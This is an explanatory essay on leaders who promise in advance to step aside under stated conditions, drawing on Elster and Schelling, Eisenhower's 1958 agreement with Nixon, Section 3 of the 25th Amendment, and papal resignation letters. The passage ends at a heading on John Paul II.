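# Leaders who commit in advance to step aside under stated conditions

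## What it means to promise in advance to give up power

A leader can promise, while healthy and trusted, to hand over power if a stated condition later occurs, such as a disabling illness, capture by an enemy, a lost vote, misconduct or a rival's success. Presidents, popes, legislators, company directors and the founders of artificial intelligence companies have made such promises. Some were public pledges, and others were letters of resignation signed years ahead and left with a colleague. The condition is the trigger, and whoever judges whether it has occurred is the decider.

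Social scientists call such a promise precommitment, an act that limits what the same person can do, or will want to do, later. Only the leader can make the promise, and it has value because the leader holds power. But when the stated conditions are met, that same power gives the leader the lawyers, appointees and public attention to argue that they have not been met, cancel the promise, or simply ignore it.

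### Ulysses and the constitution makers

The standard illustration comes from Book XII of the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On her advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he begs, and the crew row on. Circe's instructions open Schelling's (1980) *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, an essay about people who give up smoking on New Year's Day and start again in January.

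In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain rational self-restraint. In Elster's sense, you bind yourself when you carry out one decision in order to make it more likely that you will carry out another one later. The earlier act has to set something in motion in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count. It also has to be easier than the later act would have been without it, as letting himself be tied up on a calm sea was easier for Ulysses than steering past the Sirens unaided. By this standard, a president who silently intends to resign if their mind fails has not precommitted, but one who has put a signed letter to that effect in somebody else's safe may have.

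Elster returned to the subject two decades later in *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of a book published in 2000. The chapter lists what people want protection from: passion, a change in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, where the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to act. It also lists their methods: removing an option, making it less attractive, delaying access to it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists.

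People usually think of precommitment as a calm decision that prevents a rash one later. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, examined this view and distinguished strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. Strategic precommitment is meant to change what other people do, as when a general burns a bridge in sight of the enemy. A dieter who keeps no chocolate in the house is precommitting nonstrategically, because the aim is only to control their own behavior. A leader's promise to step aside usually does both, protecting an institution from the leader's later conduct and winning trust now from voters, shareholders or colleagues. This is a reason for some suspicion, because the leader gains the trust immediately but gives up power, if at all, years later.

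Many writers have read constitutions as a way for a people to bind itself, as Ulysses did, against its own predictable follies. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an early version of this idea from Spinoza, who wrote that the kings of Persia were worshipped as gods but could not repeal a law once it was established. In the preface, however, Elster says he changed his mind under the influence of the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had written, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found the remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. Even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

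A related puzzle arises when a commitment outlasts the people who made it. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asked how government by consent can be reconciled with a founding convention that binds later generations without their consent.

A leader who promises to resign avoids that last difficulty, since the same person makes the promise and must leave. Seip's remark still partly applies. Whoever drafts the terms can often choose who decides whether they have been met, and sometimes the successor too. A rule written for "the holder of this office" may also restrain every holder except its author, who knows its gaps.

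### Why anyone would believe it

*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how the American economist Thomas Schelling came to study self-control through his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy. In a 1956 essay, Schelling asked how one person can make another believe something, and answered that it can help to give up some of your own choices where the other person can see it.

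In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. Merely announcing this achieves little, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. At any higher price, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can work this out, and gives way. The buyer could still offer more, however, and would have reason to if the house were secretly worth $30,000 to them, since paying $17,000 plus the forfeit would still leave them better off.

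In a second example from the same essay, American officials negotiating over foreign aid can hold a position firmly if Congress has fixed it by law and will not meet again in time to change it. Unlike in the first example, the officials' willingness to accept a loss doesn't matter, because they have no authority to make the concession.

A leader's promise to step aside can become more credible if staying would have worse consequences for the leader, or if the leader no longer decides whether to stay.

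### Raising the price of staying

Schelling illustrates the first method with a clinic in Colorado that treated doctors, nurses and dentists who abused drugs. Each patient wrote a letter to the state licensing board, confessing to renewed drug use and surrendering their licence, and left it with the therapist. The patient also signed a contract directing the therapist to post the letter if the patient failed to provide a urine sample or if the sample contained drugs.

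The letter changed the timing and the odds of a punishment that patients already had reason to fear. Most of them had already lost privileges or had them restricted, and all had reason to worry about their licences, but they knew from long experience that they could probably get away with one more dose. Of 1,004 samples that the first seventeen patients gave under contract, eight contained drugs. Patients used drugs in 9 of 187 patient-months with a contract in force (4.8%) and in 18 of 147 without one (12.2%). These figures need some caution because there was no control group, the therapist did the follow-up, and the more determined patients may have kept their contracts longer. Still, most of the seventeen had been using drugs daily before they signed, so the drop was large.

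A simple model carries the same logic over to a leader. Let V be what it is worth to the leader to stay in office after the trigger. Let q be the chance that someone notices the trigger, p the chance that somebody then enforces the promise, and L what the leader loses if they do. A leader who cares only about these quantities leaves voluntarily if

q × p × L > V

The units are arbitrary. Only the comparison counts.

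| Situation | q | p | L | V | Expected loss from staying | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others watch closely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 12.15 | Leaves |
| The trigger is easy to hide | 0.4 | 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 5.4 | Stays |
| Office is worth ten times as much | 0.9 | 0.9 | 15 | 100 | 12.15 | Stays |

The first two rows have the same penalty, and the people enforcing it are equally resolved. In the second row, the leader stays in power only because the trigger is easier to conceal. With the other numbers held fixed, the leader's decision changes at a q of about 0.74.

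The problem is worse in the third row, where V is 100. Even perfect detection and certain enforcement would produce a loss of only 15. At the original odds, the penalty would have to exceed about 123 before the leader chose to go. Penalties are limited because a person has only so much money, reputation and liberty to lose, whereas the value of an office can keep growing after the promise is made. V can also jump just when the leader is supposed to step aside. For example, an official whose position delays a prosecution has most to gain from keeping it on the day the evidence comes out.

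When a commitment is enforced, the leader normally loses the office as well as paying the penalty. Counting that loss changes the condition to q × p × (V + L) > V. The results in the three rows stay the same (20.25 against 10, 9 against 10, and 93.15 against 100). But as q × p approaches 1, the V terms on the two sides nearly cancel, so the value of the office matters less. With V at 100 and L still at 15, a combined chance of about 0.87 is enough to meet the condition. For a very valuable office, then, making removal nearly certain does more than increasing the penalty.

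### Removing the choice

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, but outside a few odd cases nobody ties up a president or a chief executive, so removing the leader's choice means giving it to someone else. That might be a colleague who keeps the signed resignation and can deliver it (the holder), a board with the votes to remove the leader, or an official who must treat the successor as being in charge. The outcome then depends on that person's or group's wishes instead of the leader's later ones.

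Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described how little American law helps people who try to bind themselves in advance. You can check into a residential weight-loss centre and agree to pay only if it keeps you there. But you cannot authorise it to hold you when you ask to leave, and you cannot sue it afterwards for letting you go.

A promise to oneself is not legally binding because a promise needs an addressee, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who promises only themselves never to smoke can release themselves at any time. Schelling contrasts this with enlisting in the army, which has its own interest in holding the recruit to the contract. That interest also matters in practice, because it gives the other party a reason to enforce the promise. A lender whose money is late will go to court without prompting, but nobody stands to gain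 from checking whether I did the twenty push-ups I vowed to do before breakfast.

Leaders' pledges to step aside differ in how easily the leader can get out of them. A pledge to "the nation" is made to millions of people, few of whom will do anything if the leader breaks it. A board can act on a pledge made to it, but if the leader appoints the board, one conversation may be enough to get released. It is better to make the pledge to someone whose position does not depend on the leader and who loses something if the leader stays.

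Cancelling such a promise is called revocation. The obvious argument against allowing it is that the leader will want to revoke the promise in exactly the situation it was made for. Schelling considered contracts from which the parties could not release each other. If a person confined under one was screaming, an inspector would check why, and the person would stay confined if they only wanted cigarettes.

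But Schelling also gave reasons to hesitate. A smoker who has arranged to pay a forfeit for every cigarette may learn that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. Emergencies arise that no drafter foresaw. The "wrong" self may make the commitment first, and commit to the wrong thing. Employers and other powerful people may start demanding "voluntary" vows as a condition of employment, as a party boss might demand signed resignations. Schelling gave this last objection the most weight. He wanted a way of backing out that people could not abuse to undo the commitment itself, but he did not claim to have designed one. For a leader, the nearest equivalent is probably revocation that requires an independent person's agreement or takes effect only after a delay.

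### Five questions to ask of any such promise

How much a promise to step aside restrains a leader depends on its details. Five questions reveal most of these details, and nearly all of the questions came up even at the small Colorado clinic.

1. What is the trigger? A measurable event leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "unfit to serve", but precise wording creates gaps of its own. The clinic's contract required two positive analyses of the same sample. One patient, after twelve clean months, gave two samples that contained drugs but were too small to analyse twice, and the letter stayed where it was.

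2. Who is the decider? A laboratory has no stake in a doctor's career. A leader's own physician, cabinet or board may have a large one. If the leader is the decider, the promise amounts to a forecast of how the leader will feel.

3. Who carries it out? Deciding that the trigger has occurred and acting on it are separate steps, and the second can fail by itself. Another of the clinic's patients tested positive within two weeks, went straight into residential treatment, and persuaded the therapist that posting the letter was no longer in the spirit of the agreement.

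4. Can the leader revoke it? The answer may differ before and after the trigger. It is also worth looking for quieter exits, such as an expiry date: the clinic's contracts ran for a fixed number of months, after which the patient could decline to sign another.

5. Who takes over, and for how long? The clinic could largely ignore this one, since a doctor's patients can find another doctor. A state or a company needs someone in charge the same afternoon. A successor who gains permanently has a motive to see the trigger early, and a leader who expects never to return has a motive to see it late. A short handover softens both motives, which helps to explain why a president facing an operation can afford to use Section 3 of the 25th Amendment, the provision for lending power to the vice president by letter.

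### Illness and misconduct

Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, then shouted at them to release him once he heard the song. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) describes a question often put to graduate students in a seminar on political economy: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The story leaves this problem out, but a real crew would worry about it.

When the trigger is medical, there is often a decent reason to hold leaders to their earlier promise, because they now lack something they had when they made it. Seneca, in *On Anger*, describes people who know how badly they behave when ill and give instructions that nobody is to obey them while they are sick. Schelling similarly distinguishes people who are "not all there", because they are half asleep, sedated or drunk, from people who are overstimulated. He lists success as well as drugs among the causes of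 overstimulation, which makes the second category relevant to leaders who have just won by a landslide.

The sorting does not settle every case. Schelling's hardest example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*, who begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith cauterise the stump of his leg. Ahab is lucid and knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone. The sailors hold him down, and he later bears them no grudge. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, but grew less sure after noticing that he was judging it while perfectly comfortable himself. Doctors face a real version of the sailors' choice when psychiatric patients ask in advance to be treated over their own later objections.

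Penalties for staying in office are nearly useless as a safeguard when a leader becomes seriously ill, because someone who is delirious or unconscious cannot weigh them. The arrangement has to work without the leader's cooperation, so an outside party must decide when it applies, and power must transfer without the leader's signature. A medical trigger also has some advantages. Few people want to punish a sick leader, the leader's earlier consent carries real moral weight, and a leader who recovers may be able to return to office.

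Misconduct is a different problem. A leader who has lied to a board or broken the law may be in perfect health, understand the evidence better than anybody else, and simply not want to go. Others can't dismiss that leader's objections as the product of impaired judgment. They have to hear the objections, which takes time, and the leader may hold office throughout. Penalties can work in principle, since this leader does weigh the consequences, but q is likely to be low because wrongdoers hide what they do, and V is likely to be high because the office protects them. Signing such a promise therefore also reveals little about character, because an honest leader and a dishonest one who expects to escape detection can both sign without expecting to face a penalty.

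Other triggers involve neither illness nor fault. A captured leader may be sane, but nobody at home can tell whether a message from them was coerced. A lost vote is public, so q is close to 1 and the outcome depends on p, the chance that somebody enforces the result.

Whether a leader's behavior is misconduct or a result of illness can also change during a single case. A leader with early dementia may understand the diagnosis and choose to conceal it, then a year later be unable to understand it. A promise to resign on becoming incapable will not apply during that first year unless someone other than the leader can order an examination.

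## American presidents: Eisenhower's 1958 letter and Section 3 of the 25th Amendment

Dwight Eisenhower had a heart attack in 1955, in his third year as president. Congress then began a serious discussion of presidential illness that went on for years, according to the American Cornerstone Institute's *Presidential Succession Part Two*. The Constitution at that time passed the president's powers to the vice president in case of "inability", but it did not define the word or specify who would decide when it applied. When Eisenhower's health revived these two problems, Time's *The Presidency* noted that John Dickinson of Delaware had raised both at the Constitutional Convention.

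The gap had already caused trouble when James Garfield became incapacitated in 1881 and when Woodrow Wilson had a disabling stroke in 1919. Neither man's vice president took over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*, at least two vice presidents held back because nobody knew whether a president who recovered could get his powers back. Taking over, even to help, might therefore have removed the president permanently.

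Eisenhower had two more disabling illnesses, in 1956 and 1957. His administration wanted a constitutional amendment that would let presidents declare their own disability in writing, or let the vice president declare it with the written approval of a majority of the cabinet. Congress had not passed one by February 5, 1958, when Eisenhower set out a private arrangement in a letter to Vice President Richard Nixon. The White House released the terms on March 3, and The Harvard Crimson's *Silent Partners* credited public opinion with forcing the release.

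The published text, *Agreement Between the President and the Vice President as to Procedures* (1958), has three operative clauses:

1. If he could, Eisenhower would tell Nixon that he was unable to act, and Nixon would serve as acting president.
2. If Eisenhower could not communicate this, Nixon would make the decision himself, after whatever consultation Nixon thought appropriate.
3. In either case, Eisenhower would determine when the inability had ended, and would then resume his full powers.

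Eisenhower took a broad view of what might make him unable to act. The legal scholar Joel Goldstein (2020), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, lists the examples from the February letter, including disease, an accident and a failure of communications while the president was traveling. Even an inability lasting a few hours could be enough if an urgent decision had to be made in that time.

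These terms suited an unconscious president, because Nixon could act within minutes, without assembling the cabinet, and Eisenhower could count on getting his powers back. The terms were much less useful if the president could talk but could not govern. On a strict reading, Nixon could decide alone only if Eisenhower was incapable of telling him about the problem, and even then Eisenhower could end the arrangement by announcing that he felt better. Wilson, who was conscious for most of the time after his stroke, could probably have stayed in charge under the same agreement by insisting that he was fine.

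A president is an awkward judge of his own capacity to serve. In a news conference transcript published by The American Presidency Project, a reporter asks Eisenhower about a claim in Time that his illnesses had forced him to cut his workload by 25 percent. Eisenhower replies that he wishes it had been reduced but does not think it has. He may well have been right, but the agreement gave nobody the power to overrule him if he was wrong.

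### An agreement without legal force

Eisenhower and Nixon wrote that the procedures applied only to themselves. The Spectator's *On Presidential Disability*, published at the time, called the agreement purely personal, with no legal force except perhaps as evidence of what the president intended. Nixon later wrote that such letters "are only as good as the will of the parties to keep them", as quoted by the lawyer Roy Brownell in *What to Do If Simultaneous Presidential and Vice Presidential Inability Struck Today* (2017). Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, considered the arrangement unconstitutional.

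Eisenhower and Nixon had no authority to settle by letter a question that the Constitution had left open. If Nixon had signed a bill as acting president, someone could have argued in court that no such office existed. Nixon would also have had no way to make an unwilling Eisenhower hand over power.

The letter still had some value. Arthur and Marshall, the vice presidents in 1881 and 1919, had no public evidence that their presidents wanted them to step in. Nixon had written evidence, along with a promise about how the arrangement would end. As long as Eisenhower was too ill to object, the letter would have made it easier for Nixon to act and harder for others to accuse him of seizing power.

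John Kennedy made the same agreement with Lyndon Johnson in 1961. After Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, Johnson had no vice president, so he made a similar agreement with the next in line, House Speaker John McCormack, who called it "outside the law". Johnson and Vice President Hubert Humphrey made their own agreement in January 1965.

Presidents stopped issuing public letters of this kind once the 25th Amendment took effect in 1967. Spiro Agnew, Nixon's first vice president, said Nixon never discussed the subject with him, though Nixon had received Eisenhower's letter when he was vice president himself. Staff under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter drafted new agreements, but apparently neither president signed one. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush had only a verbal understanding.

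### How Section 3 works

The 25th Amendment adopted most of Eisenhower's scheme and gave it legal force. John Feerick (2025), who took part as a young lawyer, traces the drafting in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*. After Kennedy's death, Senator Birch Bayh of Indiana led the effort in Congress, with help from twelve lawyers that the American Bar Association convened in January 1964, including Eisenhower's former attorney general, Herbert Brownell. The Senate approved a text 72 to 0 in February 1965, the House approved its version 368 to 29 that April, and the states completed ratification on February 10, 1967.

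Section 3 covers presidents who declare their own inability. It works in four steps:

1. The president writes a declaration that they are unable to discharge the powers and duties of the office. No doctor or cabinet member has to agree.
2. The president sends it to two people, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the vice president is away.
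3. The vice president exercises the powers of the presidency as acting president, while remaining vice president. The president keeps the office but not its powers.
4. The president sends the same two people a second declaration, that the inability is over, and takes the powers back at once.

Lawyers disagree about exactly when power transfers. Goldstein says it transfers when the president sends the letter, whether or not anybody has received it. The Congressional Research Service (2018), in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, reads the wording as suggesting that the two officers must receive it first. If the president sends the letter before a planned operation, the difference is a few minutes. In an emergency with the telephones down, two people could each believe that they held the president's powers.

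Most of the argument over Section 3 in Congress concerned how a president would resume power. The Senate's version would have let the vice president contest the president's return and had Congress decide the dispute. The House removed that check. Representative Richard Poff of Virginia explained that presidents would be reluctant to use the procedure if they could be challenged when they wanted their powers back. The final text kept the House's change, so even a president who is plainly still unwell can end a Section 3 transfer with a letter.

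Congress deliberately left "unable" undefined. In the hearings, Bayh mentioned illness, foreign travel, breakdowns in communication and even the capture of the president as possible grounds. Feerick and Goldstein both say there are limits, and that a president may not use Section 3 to avoid a hard decision. The constitutional scholar Akhil Reed Amar (2010) takes a wider view in *Applications and Implications of the Twenty-fifth Amendment*. During Bill Clinton's impeachment in 1999, Amar suggested that a president could declare themselves politically unable to act, temporarily transfer power to the vice president, and possibly come back stronger. The Congressional Research Service reports that scholars remain divided over whether an impeached president could do this. Since nobody has to approve the declaration, a president could probably use Section 3 this way before scholars settled the question.

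Section 4 allows the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments to declare the president unable to serve without the president's consent. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president. If the president disputes the declaration and they repeat it within four days, Congress has 21 days to decide. The president returns to power unless two-thirds of each house votes that the president is unable to serve.

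Neither Section 3 nor Section 4 can transfer power if the vice presidency is vacant or the vice president is also incapacitated. Dick Cheney tried to narrow this gap by secretly signing his own resignation in advance.

### Four transfers of a few hours

Three presidents have used Section 3, four times in all, each time for a medical procedure.

| President and date | Acting president | Period | Procedure |
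|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan, July 13, 1985 | George H. W. Bush | 11:28 a.m. to 7:22 p.m. | Removal of a cancerous polyp |
| George W. Bush, June 29, 2002 | Dick Cheney | 7:09 to 9:24 a.m. | Colonoscopy |
| George W. Bush, July 21, 2007 | Dick Cheney | About two hours | Colonoscopy |
| Joe Biden, November 19, 2021 | Kamala Harris | The procedure and recovery | Colonoscopy |

Reagan followed Section 3 while denying that he was using it. In his letter he declared that he would be "briefly and temporarily incapable" of carrying out his duties, and told Bush to carry them out. He added that he was mindful of Section 3 but did not believe its drafters had meant it for such short periods, and he cited a long-standing arrangement with Bush instead. His counsel, Fred Fielding, later said that Reagan did not want to set a precedent for his successors over what he saw as a minor procedure.

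Reagan's denial that he used Section 3 has not persuaded many people. He sent the required declaration to the two required officials, and a second one to take his powers back. Bayh said Reagan could not have transferred his powers any other way, and both Ronald and Nancy Reagan accepted in their memoirs that he had used the amendment. But the denial did make the record less clear. PBS News' *AP Explains* (2020) named George W. Bush as the first president to use Section 3, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) describes Reagan's use as informal.

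How Reagan got his powers back is more worrying than the wording of his letter. A few hours after his major surgery, his chief of staff and his counsel came to his bedside and asked whether he felt well enough to resume. Reagan, who was 74, said yes and signed. He made the decision himself, and both people asking him worked for him. Critics said at the time that he should have waited longer.

George W. Bush was more careful. His 2002 colonoscopy ended at 7:29 a.m. and he was awake two minutes later, but he did not resume his powers until 9:24 because his physician, Richard Tubb, had recommended extra time to make sure the sedative had worn off. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Temporary Transfer of the Powers and Duties* (2002), Bush cited Section 3 by name and promised to send another letter once he was able to act. The only thing Cheney is publicly known to have done as acting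 president is write his grandchildren a souvenir letter during the 2007 transfer.

By 2021, presidents had a standard letter for transferring power for a morning. Biden's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2021) follows Bush's almost word for word. Both men announced "a routine medical procedure requiring sedation" and gave "present circumstances" as the reason for the transfer.

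### Times when presidents kept their powers

On March 30, 1981, John Hinckley Jr. shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Reagan was conscious when he reached the hospital, underwent emergency surgery, and stayed there for several days. The 25th Amendment had been in force for 14 years, but neither Reagan nor his cabinet used it. Bush was in Texas and had poor communications with the White House from his plane. Fielding recalled that when he went through the amendment with officials in the Situation Room, "their eyes glazed over".

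Reagan could perhaps have signed a Section 3 declaration before the operation, though an aide seems unlikely to have asked a president with a gunshot wound to do so. Once he was under anesthesia, only Section 4 was available. His lawyers afterwards compiled a binder of instructions and draft documents, which later administrations inherited.

In 1988, a commission on presidential disability led by Bayh and Herbert Brownell advised presidents to use Section 3 whenever they received general anesthesia, so that a transfer would look like an ordinary precaution instead of a sign of crisis. It also advised them to wait some time after the procedure before resuming their powers, perhaps 24 or 48 hours. Presidents have largely followed the advice about anesthesia, but none has waited that long to resume power.

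Several other occasions without a transfer fit this practice. Carter, the elder Bush and Clinton were each ready to use Section 3 if a medical procedure required general anesthesia, but the doctors did not use it in any of these cases. When Barack Obama had a colon scan in 2010, the White House specifically noted that it did not require a transfer.

Donald Trump's former press secretary, Stephanie Grisham, strongly implied in her memoir that he had a colonoscopy in 2019 without telling the public or transferring power to Mike Pence. If he had general anesthesia, he broke with his predecessors' practice, but nobody could enforce that practice and hardly anyone knew about the procedure. Trump also spent several days in hospital with COVID-19 in October 2020 and kept his powers throughout. A severe infection is the kind of case in which Section 3 could be most useful, since a patient may decline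 over several days with no obvious moment to sign a transfer of power.

There is no public sign that Trump has used Section 3 in his second term. On May 26, 2026, he spent three hours at Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington (Binkley, 2026, *Trump spent 3 hours at Walter Reed*). The Washington Times (2026) counted this as his fourth publicly disclosed medical exam since he returned to office. The White House called it a preventive medical and dental checkup, which would not normally require a transfer of power. After his April 2025 physical, the entertainment news site MEAWW reported in *Trump prescribed colonoscopy by White House doctors* that his doctors had planned a colonoscopy for 2027 and that Vice President JD Vance would probably act as president briefly.

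A series of Trump's social media posts in November 2026 led to calls for the amendment to be used against him (Ornedo, 2026, *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment After Morning Meltdown*). Critics had made the same demand after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and again over Biden's age. These demands generally concern Section 4, which nobody has ever used, according to Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today*. Section 3 doesn't apply when a president disagrees that he is unfit, because only the president can invoke it.

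### Why Section 3 does not bind a president

Section 3 lets presidents guard against their own incapacity only in a narrow sense. A president who uses it is well enough to understand the situation, knows roughly when the inability will start, and expects it to last for hours. The letter invoking Section 3 protects the country during those hours, but it does not restrain the president, who will be unconscious for most of them and can take back the powers of office on waking.

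Unlike Ulysses at the mast, a sedated president has no wishes to restrain. The president's earlier and later wishes can conflict only after the president wakes up and wants the job back, perhaps too early. Section 3 then lets the president return by sending a second letter. Bush waited two hours in 2002 because he chose to take his doctor's advice. Even if his first letter had said he would stay away until noon, he could have sent the second at 7:31.

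This also makes presidents willing to use Section 3. They lose almost nothing by giving up power for a few hours while they are asleep, and they run no legal risk of being kept out afterwards. Poff and his colleagues in the House saw that a check on the president's return would protect the country better each time a president used the procedure, but that presidents would use it less often. They accepted weaker protection in exchange for more frequent use, which seems the right choice when a president is having a colonoscopy.

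Section 3 works much less well for a long illness. A president who was hiding early dementia would not sign the declaration, and a manic or paranoid one might see a request to sign as proof of a plot. Even a president who agreed to a transfer could end it within the hour.

### Signing now for a condition that comes later

Presidents could get around this by signing the declaration while they are well and having it take effect if a stated condition occurs. Lawyers call this a prospective declaration of inability. Presidents already do it on a very small scale. Reagan wrote his letter while fully alert, and it covered a period when he would be under anesthesia. Feerick says that declarations under Section 3 can be "prospective and conditional", and gives the example of a letter naming the hour when the vice president takes over.

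A declaration that takes effect at a set hour is simple to apply, but one that takes effect "if I have a stroke that affects my judgment" requires someone to decide whether that has happened. It also stretches the text of Section 3, which covers a president who declares that they *are* unable. Goldstein shows that the drafters meant to include an inability that was about to happen, and Herbert Brownell testified that Section 3 could cover planned surgery. But a stroke that may never happen is very different from a scheduled operation.

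Fordham Law School's *Presidential Succession Clinic Report* recommends that presidents make such declarations anyway. The president would set out situations in advance, and the vice president could start the transfer in an emergency that left no time to gather the cabinet for Section 4. The report's two examples are Reagan's surgery in 1981, when it was unclear who was in charge, and September 11, 2001, when George W. Bush was hard to reach while officials needed a decision on whether to shoot down airliners.

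In both examples the president was unable to take part, so the proposal's main advantage is speed. It brings back the second clause of Eisenhower's agreement with a better claim to legal force, but it has the same weakness, because the vice president would judge whether the condition had occurred, carry out the transfer and receive the power. Roy Brownell notes that Section 4 involves the cabinet partly to restrain a power-hungry vice president and partly to give political cover to one who fears looking like a usurper. A vice president who acted alone on a prospective declaration would not have the cabinet's restraint or its political cover, although the president's signature would provide some cover.

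A president could set this up in two ways, which raise different legal problems. The president could send the conditional declaration to the Speaker and the president pro tempore before the condition occurs. This satisfies the requirement that the president send it, but leaves open who announces that it has taken effect. Or the president could leave a signed letter with someone, such as the vice president or the White House counsel, who would send it when the condition occurs. A critic could then object that the president never sent anything. Goldstein's account of sudden inabilities strengthens this objection, because he assumes that the president can still knowingly agree to the transfer.

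Secrecy would weaken either version. Roy Brownell warned that the public would be deeply suspicious of an official who claimed the president's powers based on a letter that almost nobody had seen. He was writing about a different emergency, in which both the president and the vice president are incapacitated, but his warning applies here too. A president who wanted a prospective declaration to work would do better to publish it, as Eisenhower did.

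The questions Feerick lists as open under Section 3 include who would judge whether the stated condition had occurred and what would happen if the president said it had not.

Suppose a president signs a declaration on Inauguration Day that takes effect if two named neurologists diagnose dementia, and sends it to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. Two years later, the neurologists make the diagnosis and the vice president announces that the transfer has taken place, but the president says the doctors are wrong. There might be a short, alarming argument about who was in charge, but the president could regain power without winning it. Under Section 3, a president can end a transfer by declaring in writing that they are able to serve. According to the Congressional Research Service, the amendment's drafters did not intend the vice president and cabinet to be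 able to challenge that declaration as they could under Section 4. A one-sentence letter would therefore restore the president's powers even if the condition had plainly occurred. The president could also have avoided the dispute by withdrawing the declaration a month earlier or refusing to see the neurologists.

The president might try to prevent this by promising in the original declaration never to send the second letter, but it is hard to see what would make that promise binding. The power to resume comes from the Constitution, which does not mention any way of giving it up in advance, and a president's earlier letter does not outrank a later one.

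The vice president could then turn to Section 4 and ask the department heads to declare the president unable to serve. Eight of the 15 would have to agree, and if the president continued to contest the declaration, so would two-thirds of each house of Congress. The president's earlier declaration would not bind any of them, but it might influence them. A nervous cabinet member could justify voting against the person who appointed them by citing the president's own statement, made in good health, that this diagnosis should mean handing over power. A prospective declaration could probably achieve no more than that against a president who resists.

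The president's right to return would be dangerous if the president were kidnapped. A prospective declaration could let the vice president take over within minutes, but the kidnappers could then force the president to sign a second letter declaring that the inability had ended. Officials would suspect coercion, but Section 3 does not give anyone the job of ruling on it. Section 4 is safer in this case because the vice president would normally stay in charge while the cabinet and Congress considered whether the letter was genuine.

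## Popes' resignation letters for illness or captivity

Popes have more reason than presidents to plan for captivity. French troops seized Pius VI in 1798 and Pius VII in 1809, and Hitler was planning to do the same to Pius XII, according to CathNews' *Paul VI* (2018). Illness is more likely, and the Catholic Church is badly equipped for it. A pope holds office for life, he has no deputy to take over from him, and nobody has the authority to remove him.

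Several modern popes tried to fill this gap by writing resignation letters in advance, to take effect if they became unable to govern. Paul VI and John Paul II both dated their letters but left open the day the resignation would take effect, and writers often mistakenly describe the letters as undated. No pope has left office through such a letter, so how well one would work is a question for specialists in Church law.

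### Pius XII's reported plan

The oldest and most poorly documented of these plans is the resignation that Pius XII, pope from 1939 to 1958, reportedly prepared in case the Nazis imprisoned him. A photo caption in the Catholic Review presents this as fact. According to The Irish Times, Pope Francis told a Spanish newspaper in 2022 only that he believed Pius had signed such a letter. The canon lawyer Manuel Ganarin repeats the story in a 2023 volume edited by Zuanazzi, Ruscazio and Gigliotti, *La sinodalità nell'attività normativa della Chiesa*, but in the conditional, which Italian writers use for unconfirmed reports. None of the three quotes the document, dates it, or names anyone who was to receive or accept it. Such a plan is plausible in wartime Rome, but these accounts do not establish that Pius wrote it down.

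The plan was sound because anyone who seized Pius would have held a former pope, while the cardinals elected a new one elsewhere. He had to write the resignation before he was captured, since one written in captivity would have looked coerced. But a secret resignation could only limit the damage from a kidnapping. To discourage one, Pius would have had to let the Germans know about the resignation, just as Schelling's house buyer had to let the seller know about the bet.

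### Paul VI's letter of 1965

Paul VI wrote his resignation by hand on May 2, 1965, less than two years after his election, when he was neither old nor ill. He addressed it to the dean of the College of Cardinals, the body that elects popes. The dean was then Cardinal Eugène Tisserant. According to the Jesuit magazine America, Paul also sent a note to his secretary of state, Amleto Cicognani, telling him about the letter and permitting him to read it.

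Paul named two triggers. The first was an illness, presumably incurable or at least long, that kept him from "sufficiently" carrying out his duties. The second was "another serious and prolonged impediment", which could include captivity. In either case, the dean could "accept and render effective" the resignation. He had to act together with at least the cardinals in charge of the departments of the Curia (the Vatican's central administration) and the cardinal vicar, who runs the diocese of Rome for the pope.

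Giving the decision to a group prevented any single cardinal from ending Paul's papacy by declaring him ill. But most of the group had a personal stake in the answer. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Cessazione dall'ufficio di Romano Pontefice* (2013) explains that the secretary of state and the heads of the Curia's departments lose their posts when the papacy falls vacant, so these men would lose their jobs if they certified that Paul was too ill to continue. Some might have preferred a pope too weak to supervise them. Others might have hoped to succeed him, which would have given them a reason to declare him ill.

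Paul VI's letter never took effect, and he remained pope until he died in 1978. The letter stayed a rumor until Cardinal Giovanni Battista Re confirmed in 2017 that it existed. Leonardo Sapienza, a priest who helped run the papal household, published the text the following year. Ganarin dates it to February 2, 1965, citing the papers from Paul's sainthood cause. The published letter supports the later date of May 2, because Paul also dated it by the church calendar, to the second Sunday after Easter, which fell on May 2 that year.

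### John Paul II's letters of 1989 and 1994

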